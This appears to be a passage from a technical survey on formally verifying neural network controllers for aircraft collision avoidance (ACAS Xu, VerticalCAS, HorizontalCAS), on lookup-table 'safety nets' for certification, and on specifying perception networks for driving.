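One approach is to find a property of single decisions that implies safety over time. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues tried this in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (2019), using VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that advises climbs and descents. VerticalCAS is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft. It has nine networks, one for each previous advisory, with 270 ReLUs each.

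The property depends on the idea of a "safeable" advisory, one that the aircraft can follow until the next decision while still being able to avoid a collision afterwards. If the network gives a safeable advisory whenever one exists, an encounter that starts in a safeable state stays in safeable states.

1. Calculate the flight path for each advisory. An aircraft with vertical speed v that must climb at a rate of at least w accelerates at a constant rate a until it reaches w. After t seconds it has climbed vt + at²/2 if it is still accelerating, and wt − (w − v)²/(2a) if it has reached w.
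2. Let the aircraft follow the advisory for one second in the two most extreme permitted ways, then apply the strongest reversal or the strongest continuation. Intruder positions from which neither avoids a collision are "unsafeable" for that advisory.
3. Leave out the positions that are unsafeable for every advisory, since no decision would help there.
4. Replace the curved boundaries of the remaining regions with straight lines, because Reluplex can handle only linear conditions, and cut the regions into slices.
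5. Ask Reluplex, for each slice, whether the network ever gives the unsafeable advisory there.

The networks do not receive the horizontal closing speed, so the team assumed the worst case, in which aircraft that lose horizontal separation never regain it.

Reluplex answered 42,032 queries in 11 hours and found 3,957 counterexamples. In 2,605 of them, the network output "clear of conflict" when a different output was correct. Refining the straight-line approximation did not change the number of counterexamples, so the approximation probably did not cause them.

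The requirement itself was part of the problem, however. In places, the region where a descent is unsafeable touches the region where a climb is unsafeable at a single point. The network's boundary between the two advisories would have to pass exactly through that point, which can't be expected of any trained network. Julian and colleagues proposed a looser requirement that leaves out positions where only one advisory is safeable. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) instead presented a predictor whose design guarantees that it gives only safeable advisories, with no loss of accuracy in the paper's collision-avoidance example.

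The method also checks every state, including any that an encounter would never reach. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues trained a small network for a toy game in which a hostile intruder tries to hit the aircraft the network controls. Of the 23.2 million cells in the state space, 185,000 were critical, meaning that only the right action at that moment could keep the aircraft safe. The solver proved the network safe in only 21,400 of these and found counterexamples in over 90 per cent of the rest. But only 9.9 per cent of encounters in a random sample entered a critical cell, so although the counterexamples show that the proof failed, they do not measure how often the aircraft would collide.

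### Following encounters forward

Julian and Kochenderfer instead calculated which states an encounter can actually reach:

1. Divide the possible situations into small cells.
2. Use the verifier ReluVal to find every advisory that the network might give somewhere in each cell.
3. Mark all cells in which an encounter can begin.
4. For each marked cell and each advisory possible there, calculate limits on where the aircraft can be one second later, and mark every cell that overlaps this region.
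5. Repeat step 4. If it marks a collision cell, the proof fails. If the set of marked cells stops changing and contains no collision cell, the aircraft stay apart for all time, because another step would only reproduce the same set.

When the intruder flies level, step 4 is simple for VerticalCAS. If h is the intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft, v the own vertical speed and a the own acceleration, then one second later

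h′ = h − v − a/2 and v′ = v + a,

so the extreme values of h, v and a give limits for h′ and v′. The method always errs on the side of marking too many cells, so it is sound but not complete, and a failed proof does not establish that a collision can happen.

For this experiment, the team trained smaller VerticalCAS networks with 125 ReLUs each and no input for the intruder's vertical speed. The proof succeeded after 5.5 hours of processor time. It still held when the own aircraft's acceleration could differ from nominal by up to 5 feet per second squared, although the guaranteed vertical separation shrank to 101 feet, one foot more than the limit.

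A three-second delay in the pilot's response made collisions reachable in the analysis. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent. A pilot who is still following an older advisory to climb then passes above the intruder, and the network may advise a climb. The advisories can keep reversing in this way, even though each one makes sense when it is issued. Adding a rule against repeated reversals restored the proof.

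HorizontalCAS is a simplified version of ACAS Xu. It has the same five advisories and uses 40 networks of 125 ReLUs each. The own aircraft always flies at 200 feet per second and the intruder at 185. Even with fixed speeds, the analysis needed 74.1 million cells, 14.8 billion queries and 227 hours of processor time. It proved that the aircraft always stay at least 1,046 feet apart, more than twice the required distance.

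This proof assumes that the own aircraft turns at exactly the expected rate and that the intruder does not turn at all. Relaxing both assumptions slightly at the same time broke it. The team then trained new networks with a lower penalty for alerts, and these tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but issued alerts more often. Initial attempts at a proof for two equally fast aircraft failed, as did an attempt that allowed position errors of 5 per cent. With such errors, many cells permitted both "strong left" and "strong right", so the analysis could not rule out that a network would alternate between them until the aircraft collided.

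The original ACAS Xu networks are larger and must work across a wide range of speeds. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air to Air Collision Avoidance*, applied forward methods to the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude. They chose ten encounters in which the two aircraft would collide if both flew straight, and let the own aircraft's starting position vary by 5,000 feet either way along one axis and 200 feet along the other. Two tools, NNV and nnenum, proved all ten safe. NNV took about 39 hours per encounter and nnenum about three minutes. In two encounters, the tools calculated noticeably different flight paths, possibly because they modelled the aircraft's motion slightly differently, but the aircraft stayed far enough apart in both.

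These proofs cover small regions around ten hand-picked encounters. None of the ten combines a slow own aircraft with an intruder flying faster than 1,000 feet per second, a combination that caused problems when two members of the same team searched the whole operating range.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the original networks for own speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second, intruder speeds of 0 to 1,200, and all directions and headings. They deliberately made favourable assumptions, namely that sensors are perfect, the own aircraft follows each advisory instantly and exactly, both aircraft keep their speed, and the intruder flies straight. A real system faces harder conditions, but it should at least be safe under these.

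To make the problem manageable, Bak and Tran rounded the state before passing it to the network, initially to the nearest 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees. All states that round to the same values get the same advisory, so one run of the network covers them all. The method therefore needs no neural network verifier and works for networks of any size or type, as long as they have few inputs.

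1. Divide all possible collisions into groups. With the intruder at the origin and flying east, there are 4 squares for the own aircraft's position, 11 ranges for its speed, 12 for the intruder's speed, 240 for the own heading, 5 possible last advisories, and 2 cases for whether the aircraft are at the same altitude throughout or converging vertically. That makes 1,267,200 groups.
2. Take one group and calculate exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
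3. Run the networks on every rounded state in that set. Keep only the states in which they would have given the advisory that led to the group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the states that remain. If none are left, no encounter ends in this group. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of them, which is beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.
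5. Replay this encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, it is a genuine counterexample. If not, halve one of the rounding intervals and search again.

The search usually found a collision of the original networks in less than a minute. Bak and Tran published four in detail.

| Own speed (ft/s) | Intruder speed (ft/s) | Encounter | What the networks did |
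|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | Same altitude, intruder ahead on the left | Advised right turns as soon as the intruder came into range, but the aircraft came within 309 feet |
| 114 | 1,100 | Same altitude, intruder approaching from behind | Turned the own aircraft into the intruder's path, to within 254 feet |
| 964 | 1,198 | Vertical separation lost after 75 seconds | Kept advising right turns until the aircraft were 499 feet apart at the same altitude |
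| 111 | 390 | Same altitude, lasting 159 seconds | Switched from "weak left" to "strong right" shortly before the collision |

The second case is the most troubling because the networks caused a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The own aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the published starting positions and speeds imply that the two aircraft would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight. Instead, the networks advised only right turns for most of a minute.

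Bak and Tran attribute the first collision to the own aircraft's low speed and suggest that the system react from further away. A strong turn in either direction may be a simpler remedy. By the same kind of calculation from the published starting state, such a turn, begun at the same moment and held, would have kept the aircraft at least 4,000 feet apart. The networks instead output a weak right turn for the first 36 seconds, which kept the own aircraft close to the intruder's path.

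The fourth collision was probably caused by the way the intruder's direction is given to the networks, as an angle between −180 and 180 degrees. When the intruder crosses the line directly behind the own aircraft, the angle jumps from one end of the range to the other, although the situation has hardly changed. In this encounter, the advisory switched at exactly that point.

### The restricted proof

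Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with finer rounding and own-aircraft speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe at these speeds for all intruder speeds in the original range. The proof covered 3.7 million groups and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The range of own-aircraft speeds is narrow, and few unmanned aircraft fly that fast, which is close to or above the speed of sound. The search found the third collision in the table just below this range, at own-aircraft speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

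The proof covers only the rounded system. Without rounding, the networks may give a different advisory in the same situation, and one different advisory can change the rest of the encounter. Making the rounding finer eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one, but it never proves the original system safe. The proof would apply to the system that flies if designers built the rounding into the aircraft's software. Bak and Tran suggest that this could be attractive for regulatory approval, because a rounded network behaves like a large lookup table. Rounding usually reduces performance slightly.

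A smaller gap is that the analysis checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second. Most collisions missed this way would probably show up in a neighbouring encounter that starts slightly earlier or later, but the proof does not guarantee this. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time. The counterexamples are still valid, because each one includes a collision at a checked instant.

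To compare their method with forward reachability, Bak and Tran also fixed the speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second, as in HorizontalCAS. They proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds, using about two hours of processor time across the server, although the original networks are more than twice the size of HorizontalCAS's.

### What random simulation would have found

Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations each for aircraft at the same altitude, and another 100 batches for aircraft converging vertically. They chose the batch size to match the earlier evaluation of the networks. The batches averaged 17.07 collisions at the same altitude and 0.07 with vertical convergence, so at least 93 of the 100 vertical batches had no collisions.

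The simulations also missed whole types of collision. In 150 million runs with both aircraft at the same altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, but the backward search found one with an intruder at 390. When the aircraft were converging vertically, the own aircraft flew no faster than 343 feet per second in any simulated collision, but the backward search found a collision in which it flew at 964.

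These frequencies do not measure the risk in real airspace, because the simulations drew speeds and directions evenly from the whole operating range and the intruder never turned. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) simulated a million encounters at the same altitude for each of several intruder behaviours. The aircraft collided in 0.0008 per cent of encounters when the intruder flew straight and in 0.04 to 0.06 per cent when it turned steadily, so assuming straight flight leaves out most of the danger. Sheikhi and Bak thought that the tools of the time still could not fully verify the unrounded system, even with a straight-flying intruder.

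### Is it enough to reduce the risk?

Designers of collision-avoidance systems can object that nobody promised safety in every encounter. They judge a system by comparing the number of collisions with and without it over many simulated encounters that resemble real traffic. The penalties used to compute the lookup tables also weigh collisions against needless alerts. Julian and Kochenderfer note that formal verification instead checks whether a collision is possible at all, however unlikely. In the earlier evaluation, which included sensor noise and manoeuvring aircraft, the networks had a collision probability of about one in 10,000.

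This is a good argument against demanding an absolute guarantee, since no system can keep a slow aircraft away from a fast and hostile one. It also makes some of the counterexamples less worrying. The second case involves one aircraft flying at 68 knots and another at 650 knots, which must be rare. Bak and Tran did not show that the networks increase the overall risk. They also did not run the lookup table on the same encounters, so the collisions might come from the table's own logic and not from its compression into networks.

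But the defence does not cover all of the findings. The collisions happened under ideal conditions, so they can't be blamed on sensor noise, a slow pilot or an unpredictable intruder. In the second case, the system created the danger. The overall collision rate counts such cases only if the simulated encounters include them, and even then a large number of successes can hide a serious fault. The speeds in the fourth case, about 66 and 231 knots, are also not unusual for a drone and a small turboprop.

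The networks are also deterministic, so every aircraft that carried them would make the same mistake in the same situation, and a developer who knows about the mistake may be able to correct it. A low average risk is a reason to accept the collisions that remain when no better advisory exists, but a much weaker reason to leave a known and avoidable fault in place. Simulation is therefore useful for estimating how much the system helps overall, and verification for finding the situations in which it does harm.

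*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) derives guarantees about the probability of safe operation for networks based on VerticalCAS, using a probabilistic model of how the aircraft move in one-second steps. These guarantees are closer to what designers want to know, but they depend on whether the assumed probabilities are realistic.

### Proofs for unlimited time

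*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) returns to the idea of reducing safety over time to conditions on single decisions. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proofs about systems that combine a controller's separate decisions with continuous motion. The method has four steps.

1. Describe a control envelope, a rule that says which actions are allowed in which state. For a car that follows another, braking is always allowed, while accelerating is allowed only if the distance and speed satisfy a certain formula.
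2. Prove in the logic that any controller that keeps to the envelope avoids collisions forever. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed action preserves.
3. Derive a specification for the network N: for all states x, if x satisfies the invariant, then the envelope allows the action N(x).
4. Prove this specification with a neural network verifier.

The equations of motion appear only in step 2, so the verifier in step 4 does not have to handle them. Most verifiers accept only linear conditions, but the specification usually contains polynomials because quantities such as braking distance depend on the square of the speed. The team's tool approximates the polynomials with linear pieces, passes the resulting queries to an existing verifier, and checks each potential counterexample against the exact formula. The tool needed about 19,000 queries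 for the collision-avoidance networks, whereas simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

Teuber and colleagues checked eight VerticalCAS networks, each with 270 ReLUs, against an envelope that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had proved safe for ACAS X. They proved that two networks, the ones used when the previous advisory was "do not climb" or "do not descend", are safe. Each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six networks were unsafe, and the tool listed every region of counterexamples, between 5,259 and 49,428 per network. In one counterexample, the network reverses a climb into a steep descent and the aircraft collide six seconds later.

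The two proofs hold for unlimited time, but only if the intruder flies level. When the intruder climbs or descends, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. The analysis also leaves out "clear of conflict", the advisory responsible for two thirds of the counterexamples that Julian and colleagues found in networks of the same size.

The six failures are compatible with Julian and Kochenderfer's proof that VerticalCAS is safe with a level-flying intruder, because the two studies checked different properties of different networks. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from their beginning and allowed only accelerations close to the expected ones. Teuber and colleagues required a correct decision in every state that satisfies the invariant, including states that an encounter might never reach with the system in use. Their proofs are therefore harder to obtain,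 but they hold regardless of how the aircraft reached a given state.

Later work extends this approach. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the logic's theorem prover to a neural network that drives a car. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) addresses the rounding errors of real computers, which the earlier proofs leave out.

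Closed-loop proofs remain difficult for new systems. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) aimed to prove that a drone follows its target path indefinitely, but one of its two tools, CORA, could not handle unlimited time, and the other, Marabou, could not handle differential equations. The study replaced this goal with two simpler tasks, one without the full dynamics and one with a time limit. Research on collision avoidance still relies on simplified systems. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS as proof-of-concept implementations and again sets the intruder's vertical speed to zero.

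Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, repair controllers that fail a closed-loop proof. Their controllers round their inputs by design, so each cell of the state space has one fixed action and the proof applies to the controller itself. When the analysis reaches an unsafe state, the repair program works backwards until it finds a point where a different action would have kept the system safe. Forbidding only the last action before a collision is often useless, because the decisive mistake may lie many steps earlier. The program changes the action only in the cells concerned, whereas retraining can introduce new faults elsewhere. It then repeats the analysis until it either proves the controller safe or reports that it found no repair. It repaired controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a simple car, but the team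 did not try it on aircraft collision avoidance.

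## Can a network be certified against the table it replaces?

Irfan and colleagues took the specifications for their small-drone networks from the lookup table. The strictest specification of this kind requires a network to give the table's advisory in every situation. Networks alone do not meet it, and the small-drone networks disagreed with the table in 5.6 per cent of situations. Some researchers therefore add a "safety net" to the networks, a store of correct answers for the situations in which a network is wrong.

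### How a safety net works

Before the system flies, the developers compare the network with the table in every situation the table covers, and save the table's answer in a safety net wherever the two differ. In flight, the system checks the safety net first and runs the network only if it finds no answer there. The combination therefore follows the table however many mistakes the network makes on its own, and a better network only reduces the number of answers the safety net has to hold.

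HorizontalCAS is a simplified version of ACAS Xu. In the form that the German Aerospace Center published in 2026, a query might describe an intruder 8,200 feet away at a bearing of 31 degrees, with a relative heading of −170 degrees. It would also include the time until the two aircraft are closest, 12 seconds, and the previous advisory, "weak left".

1. The system rounds the state to the nearest point on the table's grid, which is 9,000 feet, 27 degrees, −171 degrees and 10 seconds.
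2. It selects the network and the store for "weak left" and 10 seconds.
3. It looks for the point (9,000, 27, −171) in that store. If the point is there, the system issues the stored advisory.
4. If not, it runs the network on the rounded values and issues the advisory with the highest output.

A query takes about 20 microseconds on a desktop processor, and the system needs one advisory per second.

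### Checking whole boxes

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues introduced the design in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They argued that hand-written properties, such as the ten for Reluplex, could not support an application for regulatory approval, whereas the table is part of the system's published standard. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues extended this argument using a draft industry standard in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022).

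The 2021 controller covered aircraft at the same altitude, with speeds fixed at 438 and 414 feet per second. The remaining three inputs were the distance and the two angles, and the table's grid divides their range into 304,000 boxes. For each box, the team noted which advisories the table gives at the corners, then used a verifier to check whether the network could give any other advisory anywhere in the box.

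DeepPoly, a fast tool that uses bound propagation, took about 15 minutes per network. It is sound but incomplete, so it left some boxes undecided, and the solvers Reluplex and Planet took another 48 to 63 hours on those. Boxes still without a proof went into the safety net.

Before this correction, the two best designs agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 per cent of cases. These averages are a poor guide to accuracy in dangerous situations. Beyond 10,000 feet, 95 per cent of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so a program that always gave that advisory would match the table about as often there. Below 5,000 feet, only 15 per cent of advisories are "clear of conflict". The networks became less accurate as the distance shrank.

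Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, found the same pattern in five of the 45 networks Katz and colleagues analysed. The networks matched the tables in 92 to 99 per cent of states where the answer is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of states where the answer is a turn. Some of this gap may come from a change of table. The tables in this comparison have about 450 million grid points in total, while the table used to train such networks in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) had 120 million.

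### Checking every grid point

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center took a simpler approach. *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues, 2024) proposed storing only the individual points at which a network fails. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, August 2026) followed with complete safety nets for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, along with the code. The researchers built these without a verifier, by running each network at every grid point and storing the points where its advisory was wrong.

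To find the smallest combination, they trained networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, five times each. Three to five layers left the fewest errors. Beyond 50 to 100 neurons per layer, the median hardly improved, and the results varied more between training runs.

The choice of output had a larger effect. A network can learn to reproduce the table's score for every advisory, or only which advisory is best, with a target of 1 for that advisory and 0 for the others. The second option, one-hot encoding, cut the median share of stored points at least tenfold in the smaller networks. Damour and colleagues had found that scores worked better, but according to Christensen and colleagues, Damour's team had tried one-hot encoding on only one design, a wide network intended for scores.

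| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Hidden layers × neurons | 3 × 100 | 5 × 100 |
| Points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

(A MiB is slightly more than a megabyte, and a GiB is 1,024 MiB.)

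In the search for the best design, the vertical networks had a median error rate ten to a hundred times lower than the horizontal ones, but in the final system the vertical networks' average error rate is higher. A few very inaccurate vertical networks could cause this, since they would raise the average without moving the median. The published figures combine all the networks, so they can't be used to check this explanation.

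Christensen and colleagues compare the totals with the 4 GiB that the ACAS Xu tables need, and report reductions of almost three orders of magnitude for HorizontalCAS and slightly more than one for VerticalCAS. This comparison is misleading because the 4 GiB figure is for a much larger system. For instance, HorizontalCAS fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standard allows speeds up to 600 knots. They acknowledge that a safety net for the full system would be considerably larger.

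Compared with the simplified systems' own tables, the networks save no memory. The 40 horizontal grids have 2.15 million points in total, so a plain list with one byte per advisory would take about 2 MiB, less than half the size of the safety net. For VerticalCAS, the list would take about 35 MiB instead of 223 MiB. The study estimates that a more compact storage format would reduce the vertical total to 20 MiB, but packing the list at four bits per advisory would reduce it to about 17 MiB.

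Boniol and colleagues compressed the full-size ACAS Xu tables without a neural network. They used binary decision diagrams, which find the advisory through a series of yes-or-no questions about the rounded state and store identical parts of the question tree only once. Each of the five tables shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes. The team then checked the resulting program against every table entry. The diagrams seem better than a network for a system that needs only the table's advisory, because they are exact and leave no errors to repair.

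### What happens between the grid points

The 2021 proofs cover every value inside a box, but they are less strict at the borders between advisories. In about 13 per cent of the boxes, the corners have different advisories, and the network may give any of them anywhere in the box. The 2026 check allows only the right advisory, but it covers only the grid points.

Christensen and colleagues round every input to a grid point before it reaches the network, as Bak and Tran did. The network therefore runs only on grid points, so testing all of them amounts to a proof. Without the rounding, the test would leave inputs between grid points unchecked.

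Rounding introduces errors, however. The grid has no distances between 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so rounding can change a distance in that range by up to 4,000 feet. The grid's angles are 9 degrees apart, so rounding the bearing of an intruder 9,000 feet away can shift its apparent position sideways by about 700 feet, more than the 500 feet that define a near mid-air collision.

Whether the safety net is worse than the table in this respect depends on how the table handles values between its grid points. Christensen and colleagues say that the original implementations interpolate, blending the scores of the surrounding points, and they describe rounding as a deliberate departure. However, Julian and colleagues say that ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point, as do Boniol and colleagues. If so, the safety net's rounding is not a departure, and a system that reproduces the table at every grid point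 also reproduces it everywhere in between.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) explains that ACAS X for airliners does interpolate. As a result, an action can be best between two grid points even if it is best at neither. Suppose that between two neighbouring grid points the penalty for climbing rises from 0 to 10, the penalty for descending falls from 10 to 0, and the penalty for levelling off is 4 at both. Climbing is best at the first point and descending at the second, but halfway between them both have a penalty of 5, so levelling off is best. For such a table, agreement at the grid points would not guarantee agreement between them.

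### Training and testing on the same data

Christensen and colleagues trained and tested their networks on the same points, which would normally be a serious mistake. Developers usually keep some examples out of training to measure how the network performs on new inputs. A network that has only memorised its training examples would score misleadingly well on them.

The network can be tested on every input it will receive in use, because the table has a finite number of entries and inputs are rounded to its grid points. The correct answer for each entry is known, so the measured error rate is the true error rate over the grid, not an estimate from a sample. The goal is to memorise the table, so Damour and colleagues explicitly encouraged overfitting.

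This justification depends on the rounding. If the network received unrounded values, its behaviour between the training points would matter again, and memorisation could make that behaviour worse. The study also overstates its result in saying that training and testing on every possible scenario ensures accurate outputs in real-world use. The networks were trained and tested on every point of a grid, but the grid has two fixed speeds or, in VerticalCAS, limited climb rates, so a real encounter can lie outside it.

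### What agreement with the table does not prove

A network that copies the table perfectly also copies its faults. Jeannin and colleagues looked for such faults in a 2015 development version of ACAS X for airliners. They proved which advisories are safe in which situations, assuming that both aircraft otherwise fly straight, and then compared the table with these results at 648.6 billion grid points. If the pilot took three seconds to react, then at about 2.3 per cent of the points the table gave an unsafe advisory when a safe one was available.

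In one example, a climbing aircraft would have passed through the intruder's altitude without a collision. Following the table's advisory not to climb, it levelled off and came within 67 feet of the intruder about 20 seconds later. The developers traced this mainly to an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing and began to correct it. The 2.3 per cent is not a collision rate, because the analysis assumed that the pilot follows one advisory forever, while the real system would often correct it in time. But a safety net built on that table would have reproduced the faulty advisory, which would then have passed the comparison with the table.

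Boniol and colleagues checked the ACAS Xu tables against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the prototype networks. Property 8 holds in the table but a prototype network violates it, so a safety net would repair the network's error. Property 7, which rules out strong turns when vertical separation is large, fails in the tables when the previous advisory was "weak left" or "weak right", so a safety net would preserve those turns. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the property should then count as the correct description of the system. The table may well be right when a strong turn is needless but harmless.

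The collisions that Bak and Tran found would likewise remain if the table's own logic caused them.

The table also stores a score for every advisory, not just the best one for each state. Julian and colleagues explain that ACAS Xu cannot determine the exact state because its sensors are imperfect. It therefore averages each advisory's scores over several possible states and picks the advisory with the best average. Suppose two states are equally likely, and a left turn is slightly better than a right turn in one but disastrous in the other. The averaged scores favour the right turn, but the best advisories alone would be "left" for one state and "right" for the other, with no reason to prefer either. The system also combines scores when there are several intruders.

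Both the 2026 safety nets and the decision diagrams discard the scores. Boniol and colleagues state that their version therefore cannot directly handle several intruders. The 2021 design can use networks that output scores, but its proofs cover only which advisory scores best in a single state, so any averages of those scores would still be calculated from unverified values. "100 per cent agreement" thus means agreement for one intruder whose position and motion the system knows exactly.

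Exact agreement with the table may not be desirable. When Julian and colleagues simulated millions of encounters with sensor noise, their network did better than the table on most measures of safety and efficiency. They attribute this to the network's smooth output, which evens out artefacts of the table's coarse grid. A safety net treats every departure from the table as an error, including any that are improvements.

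### A complete reference answer

Despite these limits, a full comparison covers far more than ten hand-written properties, and Christensen and colleagues argue that it would meet several of the European aviation authority's objectives for machine learning. The comparison is possible only because the table lists an answer for every situation and the number of situations is manageable. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full speed range of ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion grid points for each combination of previous advisory and time. At 20 microseconds per query, one computer could check a grid of that size in about seven hours.

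Few other applications have such a reference. Slides by Airbus mention two candidates, estimating braking distances and estimating structural loads. In both, engineers already have a physical model that authorities have validated, but it is too demanding for an aircraft's computers, so a network could replace it. Such a model can supply the right answer for any input, but the answer is a continuous quantity, so the specification would have to allow a tolerance. The proof would also have to cover the values between the sampled inputs. Many other tasks, including recognizing objects in camera images, have no reference model to compare the network with.

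## What can be certified about driving perception?

The ACAS Xu networks take physical quantities as inputs, which makes their specifications easy to write. A perception network in a car receives the brightness values of an image and has to output what the image shows. The specification that its developers would most like to prove is short:

for all images x, if x shows a pedestrian, then N(x) = "pedestrian".

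Verifying that a network detects pedestrians requires a formula over pixel values that defines which images show a pedestrian, and nobody has one. The formula would have to cover pedestrians who are near or far, pushing a bicycle or half hidden behind a van. It could also run in the car as a pedestrian detector, which would leave little need for the network.

Seshia, Desai and colleagues point out in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that verification is most meaningful when the specification is good. In lecture slides, Seshia separates specifications for a whole system from specifications for a network inside it. The usual kinds of specification still work for the whole system. For example, "the car never comes within a metre of a pedestrian" is easy to write as a formula because it concerns positions. For the network, Seshia lists properties such as robustness, monotonicity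 and an output that stays the same under geometric changes to the image. Much of the appeal of these properties is that none of them requires a definition of a pedestrian.

### Attempts to define the objects

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains why it is hard to define a pedestrian by its parts. A logical rule can state that something with a head, a torso, arms and legs is a pedestrian, but the rule then needs definitions of "head" and "leg", which are no easier to express in pixels.

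*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes to train the definition instead of writing it. Suppose a network f turns camera images into commands such as "accelerate" and "decelerate", and a second network g recognises stop signs. The specification could then be

for all x, if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate".

A verifier can handle this because both conditions are now outputs of networks. The paper suggests that companies could share such specification networks, or that regulators could issue them as references. But the proof is only as good as g. If both networks fail on a stop sign with a sticker on it, f still satisfies the specification and the car drives on. "All x" also includes images of pure noise, and g will probably output "stop sign" for some of them. The verifier will then find counterexamples that could not occur on a road.

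*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) applies a related idea to a network from Audi that computes the car's next waypoint and orientation directly from an image. A small extra network estimates from the values of a few neurons in a late layer of the Audi network whether the image has some feature, such as a bend to the right. The verifier can then start at this late layer instead of at the image's millions of pixels. The proof remains sound because an output that is acceptable for all values the layer might have is also acceptable for those that real images produce. However, the layer could in principle have many values that no image produces, and a specification over all of them is likely to fail. The method therefore proves the property under an assumption about the layer's values, and this assumption must be justified separately.

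### Small changes to every pixel

Local robustness can be specified without defining what a stop sign looks like. For a photograph x₀ that a person has labelled, it requires only that the network's label stay the same when each pixel value changes by at most ε. The reasoning is that a change too small to notice cannot turn a stop sign into something else.

Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan of the West University of Timisoara contributed three traffic-sign classifiers to the verification competition. They trained the networks on photographs of German road signs in 43 classes, at 64 × 64, 48 × 48 and 30 × 30 pixels. Most or all of the weights can only be +1 or −1, which saves memory and energy in a car's computer. The first two networks label 96.5 and 95.3 per cent of German test images correctly, and the smallest labels 81.5 per cent correctly. For each network, Eraşcu and Postovan picked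 three test images at random and set ε to 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, presumably on the usual 0 to 255 scale. This gave 45 queries, each with an eight-minute limit.

No tool proved any of these queries in 2025 or 2026. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 43 of the 45 in 2025, and Ladner and colleagues report 36 for 2026. The images probably differed between the two years and the organisers had tightened their check on counterexamples, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the tool got worse. Only nine of the queries have ε = 1, so at least seven of those had a counterexample in 2025. If the scale is the usual one, a change of one brightness level, which no person would notice, was enough to change the label.

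The binary neurons in these networks are probably part of the reason, because a binary neuron's output jumps from −1 to +1 when its sum crosses zero, while a ReLU's output changes gradually. But the result also shows how little test accuracy has to do with robustness, since two of the three networks have good test accuracy.

Results are better on a benchmark for object detection. Its network is a version of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller core. It takes colour images of 52 × 52 pixels, divides them into 169 cells and outputs five candidate boxes per cell, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. The specification requires that, under any small change to the pixels, at least one box still reports the same object with a confidence above a threshold. α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 specifications in 2025 and 66 in 2026, and no tool found a counterexample. Another tool, NNV,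 reported 71 proofs in 2025, but it has a mode that gives only probabilistic guarantees. On a different image benchmark that year, 19 of NNV's 190 reported proofs conflicted with counterexamples under one of the two scoring rules, so its figure of 71 is somewhat doubtful.

The detector probably did so much better than the classifiers because its developers trained it on deliberately perturbed images and because the specification is lenient. The specification requires only one of 845 boxes to be right and allows any number of boxes around objects that do not exist. In a car, a phantom obstacle can cause an emergency stop on a motorway. The published description also omits the size of the pixel changes, which makes the share of proofs hard to interpret.

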